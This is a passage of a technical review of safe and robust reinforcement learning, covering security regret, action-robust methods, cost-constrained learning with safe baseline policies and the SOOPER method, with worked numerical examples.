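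The team can't observe the response gap, and Sun and Wang prove that this is a fundamental obstacle. They construct two one-step problems that look identical to the learner and in which its return regret is zero. In at least one of them, its expected security regret still grows by at least 0.5 per episode, with rewards between 0 and 1. For example, suppose an attack the learner has never seen would ruin plan A in one problem and plan B in the other. Whatever the learner does, it uses the vulnerable plan at least half the time in one of the problems. A period without attacks therefore doesn't show that a policy is safe.

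When the attacker always acts to hurt the learner as much as possible, the gap is zero and learning becomes possible. With S states, A joint actions and H steps per episode, the expected security regret over K episodes is at most on the order of H²S√(AK), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks toward zero as K grows, provided the learner can solve a planning problem for which no fast method is known.

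The guarantee is of little use for early training, though. With Sun and Wang's constants and a problem the size of puddle world (36 cells, 12 joint actions and 10 steps per episode), the bound improves on the trivial one only after nearly 4 trillion episodes. Worst-case bounds are usually very loose, and an actual learner might do far better, but we can't use the theory to estimate how exposed a team would be in its first hundred episodes.

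### Safe multi-agent learning in 2026

Even trustworthy teammates might collide. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) aim to keep a team of such agents safe at every step, including during training. They split each robot's control into two levels. A learned policy picks a nearby point for the robot to head for, and a fixed controller steers it there without letting it come too close to anything.

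The controller keeps a minimum distance from each nearby object. This distance is the sum of a safety radius, a small constant and the braking distance v²/(2a), where v is the speed at which the two approach each other and a is how hard they can brake. For example, a robot that approaches an obstacle at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. The controller removes the part of any proposed action that would violate the minimum distance and lets the rest through. The learned policy can therefore explore badly without causing a collision, as long as the model of the robot's motion is accurate.

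This safety exists before first contact because the designer supplies the equations of motion and the definition of a collision. The policy can then learn from very little. Guo and colleagues report that policies trained with 3 agents and 3 obstacles still worked with up to 21 of either, with almost perfect safety rates.

The guarantee depends on the partner, however. When two robots approach each other, the controller assumes that both will brake, so it calculates with twice the braking power and half the braking distance. In the example above, each robot would allow half a metre for braking. If one has a fault and doesn't brake, the other needs the full metre. A designer who expected such faults could assume that only one robot brakes, but the robots would then have to keep wider gaps between them.

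Another way to address training harm is to limit its total. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the total amount by which a team exceeds its collision limit over K training episodes. Episodes below the limit don't offset those above it. The learner adjusts a penalty for collisions after each episode, with a step size η. The bound has one term proportional to 1/η, because small steps take a long time to reach the right penalty, and another proportional to ηK, because large steps keep overshooting it. With the best choice of η, the bound grows with √K, so a hundred times as many episodes make it about ten times as large.

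The bound applies to harm during training, but most of that harm could still come at the beginning. It also averages over the team, so one robot could collide often while the others kept the average down.

More often, researchers measure safety after training. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation if the agents break a safety constraint at any point in it. This measure is strict and useful, but the paper applies it only to separate test episodes. Its training score adds the penalty for violations to the task loss, so a better score could mean that the agents are safer or just more efficient.

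*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) addresses how to decide which agent should change its behaviour when the whole team causes an accident, a problem that the joint Q-table avoids in small tasks. Suppose three robots are pushing a package toward an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all stop pushing, although only one of them needs to push sideways. Zheng and colleagues use a model of the motion to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the collision, and divide the penalty in proportion. If the effects are 6, 3 and 1, the robots receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the penalty.

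This helped considerably. With one obstacle in the way, the trained robots delivered the package without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of test episodes, compared with 7.0% for the best competing method that also penalised collisions. With three obstacles, the figures were 3.5% and 2.2%. These measurements came after 15 million steps of simulated training, and even then the robots hit the single obstacle in 18% of episodes. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the robots hit obstacles during training, when they were still learning to push.

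## How much pessimism to assume, and when

The designer of an agent that allows for deviations has to describe them before training starts, including what might take control from the agent and how often. The designer also has to consider timing, because a degree of caution that helps a new agent might hold back an experienced one, or the reverse.

### A random fault or an attacker

In Klima and colleagues' experiments, the κ methods planned for an attacker who always picks the worst action, but a fault such as a broken motor doesn't select actions for the harm they do. The difference is modest on the cliff grid, where one random action in four is the dangerous one. But if a task had a hundred actions and only one was disastrous, a random fault would pick it in one takeover out of a hundred, while an attacker would pick it every time. An agent that planned for the attacker would then overstate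 the danger from random faults a hundredfold.

In return, the designer gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing the kind of fault. It follows from a model that Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, call a probabilistic action-robust decision process. At each step, the executed action comes from the agent's policy π with probability 1 − ρ and from an adversary's policy π′ with probability ρ. The combined policy is

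(1 − ρ) π(a|s) + ρ π′(a|s)

The value of π is its expected return against the most damaging π′. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* builds on this model and shows that the best achievable values satisfy the Q(κ) formula with ρ in place of κ. The formula is a weighted average of the highest and lowest Q-values. Klima and colleagues reached this formula by changing an update target, while Tessler and colleagues started from a game between two players with opposed interests.

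The guarantee holds because the adversary in the game may follow any policy, including copying the agent. Suppose the designer sets ρ to 0.2 and a faulty motor acts at random 5% of the time. This is the same as an adversary that has control 20% of the time, copies the agent in three quarters of those cases and acts at random in the rest. The motor can't do more damage than the worst adversary with that much control, which the agent has prepared for. If the agent has learned its Q-values correctly, the robust value is therefore a lower limit on the expected return for any deviation at a rate up to ρ. The probability of deviation can't exceed ρ at any step, whatever happened before, so a takeover that lasts for several steps breaks the guarantee.

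Tessler and colleagues also studied a version for continuous actions, in which the adversary adds its action a′ to the agent's action a instead of replacing it, so the executed action is (1 − ρ)a + ρa′. They compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and this one to a constant force, such as the extra weight when a robot is heavier than its designer expected.

In the probabilistic version, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but in the additive version the agent may have to randomise. For example, suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, ρ is 0.5, and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is 0. If the agent tosses a coin between 1 and −1, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does. An agent prepared for sudden pushes, as in the probabilistic version, could therefore be badly prepared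 for a steady push, as in the additive version.

Tessler and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots and found that agents trained for robustness often did better even when nothing disturbed them. So pessimism about actions doesn't always reduce performance, although this result concerns trained agents. Research on the subject is still fairly thin, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes robustness to altered actions as less explored than robustness to altered observations.

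### How much experience the robust values take

Klima and colleagues proved that their methods converge but not how fast. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* fills this gap with a new algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower estimate for every Q-value, separated by a margin that shrinks as the agent gathers data. The agent chooses the action with the highest upper estimate, but with probability ρ the algorithm instead executes the action with the lowest lower estimate, to imitate the adversary.

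The results apply to a table with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. As with Sun and Wang's security regret, the regret over K episodes is the total gap between the best robust value and that of the agent's current policy. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

The algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. Even without an adversary, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Planning for an adversary therefore doesn't make learning harder in the worst case, at least in how the number of episodes grows.

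A second algorithm in the paper updates only the entries the agent has just visited, as Q-learning does, and needs on the order of SAH⁵/ε² episodes. With 100 steps per episode, that bound is 10,000 times as large.

These bounds have two weaknesses for early safety. First, they are so large that on the cliff grid, with 48 cells, 4 actions and 100 steps per episode, the regret bound improves on the trivial one only after about 90 million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Second, the regret measures how well each policy would withstand an attack, not the harm done while the agent learns. The algorithm deliberately takes harmful actions and treats untried ones optimistically. It is meant for a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

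The paper also reports experiments on the cliff grid and on a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The algorithm trained with ρ = 0.2. In the tests, either a random action or a fixed harmful one sometimes replaced the agent's choice. The harmful action was a step down on the cliff grid and a push to the left on the cart. Under both kinds of disturbance, the robust agent earned much more reward overall than a similar agent that had not planned for deviations. This supports the idea that preparing for an attacker also protects against random faults.

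It also converged faster than the κ method, which is plausible because it learns a model of the grid and recalculates values across the whole table after each episode. Information about one fall can then reach distant cells at once, whereas in Q(κ) it spreads one step at a time.

### What a wrong setting costs

The designer rarely knows the true rate of faults or attacks. To test the effect of a wrong κ, Klima and colleagues trained agents with one fixed value and then attacked them at various rates, in puddle world in 2018 and in both grids in 2019.

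| Test | κ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle world 2018, with communication | 0.01 | Q(κ) beat the ordinary methods up to an attack rate of 0.05 |
| Puddle world 2018, with communication | 0.1 | Q(κ) beat them from an attack rate of 0.1 upward |
| Puddle world 2018, no communication | 0.01 | Both κ methods about level with Expected SARSA, clearly ahead of Q-learning and SARSA |
| Puddle world 2018, no communication | 0.1 | Expected SARSA(κ) beat all the ordinary methods |
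| Cliff grid 2019 | 0.1 | κ methods about level with SARSA, whose results varied widely |
| Puddle world 2019 | 0.1 | κ methods beat all the ordinary methods |

Klima and colleagues concluded in 2018 that their methods tolerate errors in κ "within some bounds". With communication, Q(κ) tolerated underestimates better than overestimates. At κ = 0.01, it kept its lead when attacks were five times as frequent as it assumed, but at κ = 0.1, it had already lost its lead when attacks were half as frequent as assumed. The likely reason is that the agents take a longer path at κ = 0.1. The two extra steps are only worthwhile if they prevent at least one 1,000-point accident in every 500 trips.

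The 2019 test is less informative about overestimating the attack rate. Klima and colleagues chose fairly high attack rates, around 0.1, so the results don't show how much κ = 0.1 would reduce performance if attacks were very rare.

An agent that loses its lead by being too cautious may still be only slightly behind. On the cliff grid, an agent that knows the grid loses at most 4 points per trip through excessive caution, the difference between the 17-step route and the 13-step one. It can lose far more through too little caution. An agent with κ = 0.001 takes the edge route, and if the true attack rate is 0.1, it loses over 200 points per trip in falls alone. On this grid, a designer who is unsure what κ to use should therefore risk setting it too high rather than too low.

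That advice depends on having a safe way to finish the task. Suppose a robot can stay at its dock for 0 points or cross a narrow bridge for 20. The bridge has ten exposed cells, and a fall costs 100 points and ends the trip. Crossing is worthwhile if the chance of a takeover per step is below about 0.018. With κ = 0.1, the robot never crosses. If the true rate is 0.001, it gives up almost 19 points on an average trip and collects no experience on the bridge.

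If faults occur independently, a designer can use data to set κ. After n steps without a fault, the true fault rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The Q(κ) agent leaves the cliff edge at a κ of about 0.0019, so justifying a lower setting would take around 1,600 steps without a fault. This rule doesn't work for an attacker, who can wait before striking, as in Sun and Wang's hidden attacks.

All the tests with a wrong κ used agents that had finished training. The closest evidence about new agents comes from the 2019 training runs without attacks, where the κ methods took an early lead. A κ of 0.1 was much too high for the actual rate in those runs, but it still seems to have been useful.

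### Should caution shrink or grow?

If κ stands for the rate of motor faults, there is no reason to change it as the agent learns. The motor fails as often in the thousandth episode as in the first, so lowering κ to zero removes protection the agent still needs.

Caution about the agent's own uncertainty, by contrast, can decrease as the agent learns, so confidence-based methods start cautious and relax as data arrive. The margin around each estimate is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so after 100 visits it is a tenth of what it was after one. The argument for being most careful at the start is that a new agent has the least information about where the hazards are.

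Other researchers have argued for the opposite order, saying that early caution stops the agent from learning. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied methods that try to improve the agent's worst results by collecting a batch of episodes and learning only from the worst few percent.

One example is a maze with a short and a long route to a goal worth 16 points. On the short route there is a 20% chance of meeting a guard, who takes 32 points on average. The average loss is only 6.4 points per trip, but in the worst 5% of trips it is about 76, so a cautious agent should take the long route. The standard method, which trains the agent only on its worst episodes, never teaches it to do so. At the start, the agent reaches neither the goal nor the guard in most episodes, and these all have the same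 low return. The worst episodes therefore give no information about which actions were better. When the agent does happen to take the long route, the method discards that episode because its return is too high.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it can be nearly permanent. If the worst 25% of outcomes are identical and the agent learns from the worst 5% of each batch of 400 episodes, its chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million. To prevent this, they train the agent on all the episodes at first and gradually narrow the selection to the worst ones. In three simulated tasks, including a driving task, this approach learned faster than the standard method and achieved better average and worst-case results.

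The proof doesn't apply to the κ-operator, which learns from every step, including the good ones. The second part of the remedy exposes the agent to riskier conditions, such as more frequent guards. This speeds up learning in a simulator but would increase harm during training anywhere else.

*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts with agents that favour risk and gradually moves them to a chosen level of caution. This sped up learning in StarCraft battles, but making the change too slowly worsened results. By contrast, in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022), pessimistic agents explored more than optimistic ones and performed better. The paper's explanation is that an agent focused on bad outcomes keeps moving on, because once it has fixed its behaviour in one problem area, another becomes the worst. Whether caution suppresses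 exploration therefore depends on whether the agent responds to a bad result by trying something else or by staying where it is.

### How SHAPO works

The most direct recent argument for growing caution comes from Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*. The name stands for Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization. The method concerns agents whose policy is a neural network, and it makes each change to that network pessimistic:

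1. It uses recent experience to estimate which small change to the network's parameters would most improve the policy.
2. It moves a short way in the opposite direction, to a nearby policy that should do worse. A limit, δ, sets how far the action probabilities may shift.
3. It calculates the direction of improvement again from this worse policy.
4. It applies that new direction to the original policy.

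The reasoning for pessimism is that an agent with little data can't be sure its parameters are right. If a slightly different policy would do much worse, the agent should learn as though it might have that policy.

In a simplified case, the agent picks a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and learning shifts the mean. An ordinary update has size |A| × |a|, where a is the number picked and A measures how much better or worse than average it turned out. For a rare action that turns out badly, with a = 3 and A = −10, an ordinary update moves the mean away from the action with size 30, while SHAPO with δ = 0.005 does so with size 39. If the same action turns out well, with A = 10, SHAPO moves the mean toward it with size 23 instead of 30. For a common action, a = 1, the updates are almost the same size, 9.9 for SHAPO and 10 for the ordinary update.

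So the agent reacts more strongly to rare accidents and less strongly to rare successes. As with the κ-operator, it has to experience an accident before it can react. At δ = 0.0001, the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, the agent in this example reacts only about 4% more strongly than usual to the rare bad action.

### What "growing" pessimism means here

To say how pessimistic a given δ is, Mani and colleagues treat the agent's uncertainty about its parameters as a normal distribution that narrows as the number of samples, n, increases. Moving to a worse policy then amounts to planning for a particular percentile of the possible results. The 5th percentile, for example, is a result worse than 95% of the others. The relation is

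δ = z² / (2n)

where z is the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution, about −1.64 for the 5th percentile. The designer can keep δ constant, in which case the percentile becomes more extreme as n grows, or keep the percentile constant, in which case δ shrinks. The following figures come from the formula:

| Samples | Percentile if δ stays at 0.0001 | δ if the percentile stays at 5% |
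|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 0.0135 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.00135 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.000135 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0000135 |

Mani and colleagues prefer a constant δ. They describe it as a schedule of increasing pessimism, which leaves the agent free to explore early and guards against unsafe regions later. But the method shifts the policy by the same amount throughout, so the pessimism grows only relative to the uncertainty, which is supposed to shrink. If every sample counts as independent, almost all of this growth happens in the first 100,000 steps, or 1% of a training run of 10 million. Mani and colleagues point out that successive samples are correlated, so the effective number of samples is smaller by an unknown amount.

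They also give the opposite advice in an appendix, saying it seems sensible to lower δ as the agent gains experience and its estimates become more trustworthy. Confidence-based methods are based on the same argument.

### SHAPO's results

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing methods for learning under a cost limit. In two navigation tasks, a simulated robot had to reach goals or press buttons without entering hazardous areas. In two others, a simulated walker had to run fast without falling. They ran each version five times, for 10 million steps in the navigation tasks and 5 million in the running tasks.

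SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every task. The safety measures covered all of training, using cost per step for navigation and total falls for running. They are therefore better evidence about harm during learning than most of the tests on trained agents, although they don't separate early training from the rest. SHAPO also lowered the cost of the worst episodes, which the existing methods did not do consistently.

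The gains came from pessimism about the policy. When Mani and colleagues applied a similar adjustment only to the network that estimates values, costs sometimes rose, because the adjustment treated overestimates and underestimates alike. In a running task where the robot can't fall, SHAPO made little difference to the reward. A very small δ had no effect, while a very large one made training unstable, because the data provided little information about a policy so different from the one that had collected them.

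The constant and shrinking δ schedules both beat the existing method without SHAPO, and neither was clearly better than the other. With a constant percentile in the navigation task, settings of 1% and 40% both worked well, although the 1% setting implies a δ more than eighty times as large at every stage. If such different amounts of pessimism give similar results, the task probably can't show which schedule is better.

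### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would change only the timing of the pessimism. With Q(κ), for example, one group of agents could start with κ at 0.2 and lower it steadily to 0 over 1,000 episodes. A second group could raise it steadily from 0 to 0.2, and a third could keep it at 0.1, so all three would have the same average κ. A similar test of SHAPO would need a δ that starts small and grows, which neither of the tested schedules has.

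The researchers would have to record every accident and when it happened. It is better to count the accidents an agent has before it can reliably complete the task with a given return than to count accidents over a fixed number of episodes, because an agent that hardly moves has few accidents and learns nothing.

The test should also cover at least two kinds of task. On the cliff grid, a safe detour is easy to find, and the main early danger is falling repeatedly from the same places. With a learning rate of 0.5, a κ of 0.2 takes 10 points off a cell's value after one fall, while a κ near zero takes off almost nothing, so starting cautious should prevent more falls. The opposite order is most likely to do better on a task like the guarded maze, where the agent must explore a lot to find the safe route.

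## Staying within a cost limit by starting from a known safe policy

Adjusting κ over time changes how cautious an agent is, but it doesn't limit the harm the agent can do. A designer can set such a limit directly by posing the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward and the expected cost per episode must be at most τ.

On the cliff grid, the reward could be −1 per step and the cost 1 per fall. In the earlier experiments, a fall took 100 points off the return, so if a designer set this penalty too low, the agent would fall often to save time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a separate cost prevents an agent from raising its reward through harmful behaviour.

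The limit applies to the average cost, so the best policy can be a random mix of routes. Suppose the edge route takes 13 steps and leads to 0.2 falls per trip, while a longer route takes 15 steps and leads to none. With a limit of 0.05 falls per trip, the best policy is to pick the edge route at random a quarter of the time, for an average of 14.5 steps. An agent that always took the action that looked best in each state would never find this policy, so researchers usually solve small problems of this kind by linear programming. Even with "zero violation", which in this literature means that the expected cost never exceeds the limit, the robot can still fall an average of once in twenty trips.

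### Two adjustments for the same ignorance

A new agent doesn't know the costs, the rewards or where its actions lead. It can estimate them from averages, but an average over a few tries may be far off. The usual remedy is a confidence radius, a margin wide enough that the true value almost certainly lies within it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use

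radius = √(Z / N), with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ)

Here N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step of the episode. S, A, H and K are again the numbers of states, actions, steps per episode, and episodes. The parameter δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

In a tiny example problem with 3 states, 2 actions, 6 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is about 19.7. Costs and rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action has averaged a cost of 0.1 and a reward of 0.3 so far.

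| Times tried | Radius | Cost the agent assumes | Reward the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 (the maximum) |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The agent adds the radius to both the cost and reward estimates. This makes the cost estimate pessimistic, which keeps the agent away from unfamiliar actions that might break the limit. It also makes the reward estimate optimistic, which draws the agent toward unfamiliar actions that fit within the limit. With a single value estimate, as in the work of Rashid and colleagues, the designer had to choose between avoiding unfamiliar actions and trying them, but with two estimates the agent can do some of each.

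The table leaves out the error that arises when the agent is wrong about where an action leads, which may make its estimates for the rest of the episode wrong too. To cover this, Liu and colleagues multiply the radius for costs by 1 + HS, which is 19 in the tiny problem. The multiplier for rewards is larger because the raised costs may rule out the best policy, and the bonus has to be large enough that the policy the agent picks looks at least as good as the best one. If the limit is 3 per episode and the agent knows a policy that costs 0.6, the reward multiplier is 209.

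### Why one safe policy makes such a difference

Liu and colleagues proved two results that differ in what the agent knows at the start. Both assume that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one whose expected cost c⁰ is below the limit τ.

If the agent knows such a policy and its cost, it can achieve zero violation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs stays within the limit, from the first episode to the last. Its regret, the total reward it loses relative to the best policy within the limit, is at most on the order of

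(H³ / (τ − c⁰)) √(S³AK)

The loss per episode therefore shrinks toward zero as K grows.

If the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, and what it costs, the regret grows at the same rate but the agent may exceed the cost limit. The total violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K, an improvement on earlier algorithms, whose violations could grow with √K.

A one-step example shows that no algorithm can close the gap between these guarantees. Suppose there are two actions, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.25. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Its first policy must give at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or more. If that is the costly action, the expected cost is at least 0.5, twice the limit. An agent that already knows the safe action can take it and stay within the limit.

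A safe baseline policy also gives the agent room to explore, because it leaves part of the budget unspent. In the tiny problem, no policy can cost more than 6 per episode. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin before each episode, runs the baseline with probability 0.56 and otherwise runs a policy it has never tested. Its expected cost is at most 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 6, or about 2.98, which is within the limit of 3. So even an agent with no data can explore 44% of the time without violating the constraint. (This also shows how weak a limit on the average can be, since the untested policy might do the maximum possible harm whenever it runs.)

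Liu and colleagues' zero-violation algorithm runs only the baseline policy until the baseline's pessimistic cost estimate falls below (τ + c⁰)/2, the midpoint between its true cost c⁰ and the limit τ. After that, other policies also have pessimistic cost estimates within the limit, and the agent picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

The algorithm for the other case can't wait in this way because it has no policy to fall back on. It penalizes cost, and increases the penalty after episodes in which the estimated cost plus a safety margin exceeds the limit. The margin starts large and shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. The cost estimates themselves are optimistic, so the margin is the only source of pessimism.

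At first the margin may be so large that no policy can satisfy the tightened limit. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the margin in the tiny problem takes about 36 million episodes to shrink to half of the unspent budget. The bound on total violation is roughly proportional to that number, so it gives almost no information about a new agent's violations. Liu and colleagues note that this algorithm violates constraints in the initial episodes.

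The way they count violations in this case weakens the guarantee further. They add up the differences between expected cost and the limit, including negative ones, so episodes below the limit cancel out those above it. An agent that exceeds the limit by 2 in each of 1,000 episodes and then stays 2 below it for another 1,000 has a total violation of zero. Adding up only the amounts above the limit gives 2,000. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) call the second measure "hard" violation and explain that the first allows a policy to oscillate between safe and unsafe behaviour.

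### The phase in which only the baseline runs

Running only the baseline policy keeps the early episodes within the limit, but the agent earns no more reward than the baseline does during this phase. The length of the phase therefore matters in practice.

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented Liu and colleagues' zero-violation algorithm and found that it followed the baseline for very long stretches. One of their test problems has the same dimensions as the tiny problem above. The agent moves around a circle of three states, or stays put at a cost of 1. The limit is 3 per six-step episode, and the baseline uses 0.6 of it.

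According to the formulas, the agent stays on the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls from far above the limit to 1.8. For that to happen, the confidence margins of all six steps can total at most 1.2. Even in the most favourable case, where the baseline does the same thing every time, each margin is 19√(Z/k) after k episodes. In a run of a million episodes, the margins become small enough after about 220,000. A run of 100,000 episodes would end with the agent still on the baseline.

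Bura and colleagues' own algorithm is called DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration). It raises cost estimates and adds a reward bonus as before. Its second kind of optimism is to plan with whichever transition probabilities make the task look easiest, among those compatible with the data collected so far. A policy that is safe under such a favourable model may be unsafe in reality, so DOPE makes the penalty on costs large enough to cover any difference between the model it picked and the true one.

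DOPE also uses a more economical confidence radius, which depends on how variable the results of an action have been. In the three-state problem, every action always leads to the same next state, so the margin for that source of error shrinks in proportion to 1/N and not 1/√N. In the same favourable case as before, DOPE's condition for leaving the baseline could hold after roughly 7,000 episodes. In general, the phase lasts on the order of

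S²AH⁴ / (τ − c⁰)²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A baseline that uses almost the whole budget is therefore a poor starting point, even if it earns a lot, because halving the unspent budget makes the phase four times as long.

Bura and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs. The other test problem was media streaming, where the agent can use a fast connection for at most half of the ten steps on average and tries to keep the playback buffer from emptying. An algorithm without pessimism about costs learned fastest but broke the limit repeatedly. DOPE and Liu and colleagues' algorithm never broke it, and DOPE stopped using the baseline policy much sooner. Less cautious baselines reduced the lost reward slightly.

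Yu and colleagues refined the method in 2024 under the name DOPE+. The original penalty assumes that a mistake about the next state could affect the cost of the rest of the episode by as much as H. DOPE+ uses the fact that such large differences can't occur at every step of the same episode. This reduces the phase on the baseline from order H⁴ to order H³, and the bound on regret becomes

(H^2.5 / (τ − c⁰)) S√(AK)

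No algorithm can get regret below the order of H^1.5 √(SAK), even without a cost limit. If the unspent budget is a fixed share of H, the upper bound differs from this lower bound only by a factor of √S and logarithms.

Yu and colleagues also found and corrected a small error in DOPE. Its proof requires that the penalty never grow as data arrive, but the original penalty sometimes could.

The improvement matters mostly for long episodes, because the main term of the new penalty has a coefficient of 8√H, compared with 2H in DOPE, and is smaller only when an episode has more than 16 steps. In an experiment on a modified three-state problem with 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ lost less reward than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither exceeded the cost limit. But the new penalty also includes a term with a factor of 10,000H²S², which, with the constants in the theorem, would still exceed 100,000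 per step at the end of the run, although no real cost is above 1. The experiment presumably used much smaller constants, and if so, the proof doesn't explain why the agent stayed safe.

### How SOOPER decides when to retreat

All of these algorithms keep a separate count for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. They also choose a policy before each episode and follow it to the end. Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), removes both restrictions. It lets the agent start an episode with a new policy and switch to the baseline partway through.

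The designer trains the baseline in a simulator or on recorded data to be cautious about how the real system might differ. SOOPER then follows these steps in each round of learning.

1. It trains a group of neural networks on all the data so far to predict what an action will do. Where the networks disagree, it treats the outcome as uncertain.
2. It estimates what it would cost to take a given action now and follow the baseline from then on. To every predicted cost it adds λ times the networks' disagreement at that point. The result is a pessimistic value estimate for the retreat.
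3. During a real episode, it keeps a running total of the cost so far.
4. Before each action, it adds this total to the pessimistic cost of the action and the retreat. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the baseline acts.
5. Between episodes, it improves the new policy inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the agent has used up 2. It considers a shortcut, after which the baseline would take over. The networks predict a further cost of 1.5, and their disagreement along the way adds up to 0.5. With λ = 2, the sum is 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, so the agent takes the shortcut. With λ = 4, it is 5.5, and the baseline acts instead. (The actual method also discounts later costs.)

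Unlike the κ-operator, SOOPER's cost estimate assumes that a competent controller takes over at the next step. An exploratory action is therefore acceptable if the agent can still recover from it, even if continuing in the same direction would be disastrous.

If training inside the model ignored the switching rule, the new policy might learn a fast route that the agent could never complete in reality because the baseline would keep taking over. SOOPER therefore ends a simulated episode when the baseline would step in, and gives the agent a low estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from there. The agent then learns to avoid the switch whenever it can earn more without it. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature, the agent kept incurring high costs and didn't reach the best performance possible within the limit. As in DOPE, a bonus for uncertainty encourages the policy to collect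 informative data.

### What SOOPER guarantees and what it needs

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also show that regret over N episodes is at most on the order of Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system. The bound on regret per episode shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which is true of very smooth systems but not of every system the theorem covers.

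The proof assumes that:

- The baseline meets the limit under every model of the system that is plausible at the start.
- The true system stays within the model's confidence bounds.
- Small changes in state or action have limited effects on what happens next, on reward and on cost, and the designer knows how limited.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution, although the result extends to similar ones.

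Nobody can check the second assumption in advance for a group of neural networks, which may all make the same wrong prediction. The λ in the proof is also very large because it includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. In the experiments, λ is a setting the designer can adjust.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

The main experiment covered five simulated tasks, including driving a race car. Wendl and colleagues first trained each baseline in a simulator with the wrong physics, then continued training in the correct one. For example, one of the wrong simulators ignored the interaction between the car's tyres and the ground. They ran each method with five random seeds and estimated its cost from batches of 128 trajectories. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks. In tasks where a competing method also stayed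 within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more.

The reported figure is the highest average cost at any point in training, so a violation in the first few rounds would show up in it. This is some of the most direct evidence on early safety so far. But the figure is an average over a batch of 128 trajectories, so a few bad ones could go unnoticed.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that makes 60 control decisions per second and has to get around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning roughly twice the baseline's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so halving the speed cuts the cost to a quarter. The car could therefore hit tyres gently a few times and still stay within the limit. In another test on the same car, the baseline came from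 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

Several smaller tests show what the result depends on:

| What Wendl and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Strength of pessimism λ, in a task of swinging a pole upright on a cart | Higher values kept costs within the limit more reliably; lower values earned more reward |
| Caution of the baseline, at three levels | All three led to near-optimal policies within the limit |
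| Random disturbance of every action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Costs stayed within the limit in all tasks, with no drop in performance |
| Goal radius halved from 0.3 to 0.15, with a baseline trained on the larger goal | SOOPER learned the new task; agents that learned from scratch failed within 200 episodes |

The first row is the closest match here to the κ experiments, which varied the amount of pessimism. Wendl and colleagues found no large loss of reward at the higher settings, but they report only the direction of the effect, not its size, and tested it on only one task. The third row tests small random deviations. SOOPER handled them although neither the baseline nor the switching rule accounted for them. Deviations that an attacker timed for the worst moment would be a much harder test.

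The last row shows that a baseline can help the robot learn as well as prevent accidents. Wendl and colleagues also tried a hand-written fallback that only braked. It kept the robot within the limit, but learning was slower than with a fallback that already had a rough way of reaching the goal.

### Certifying a place the agent has never visited

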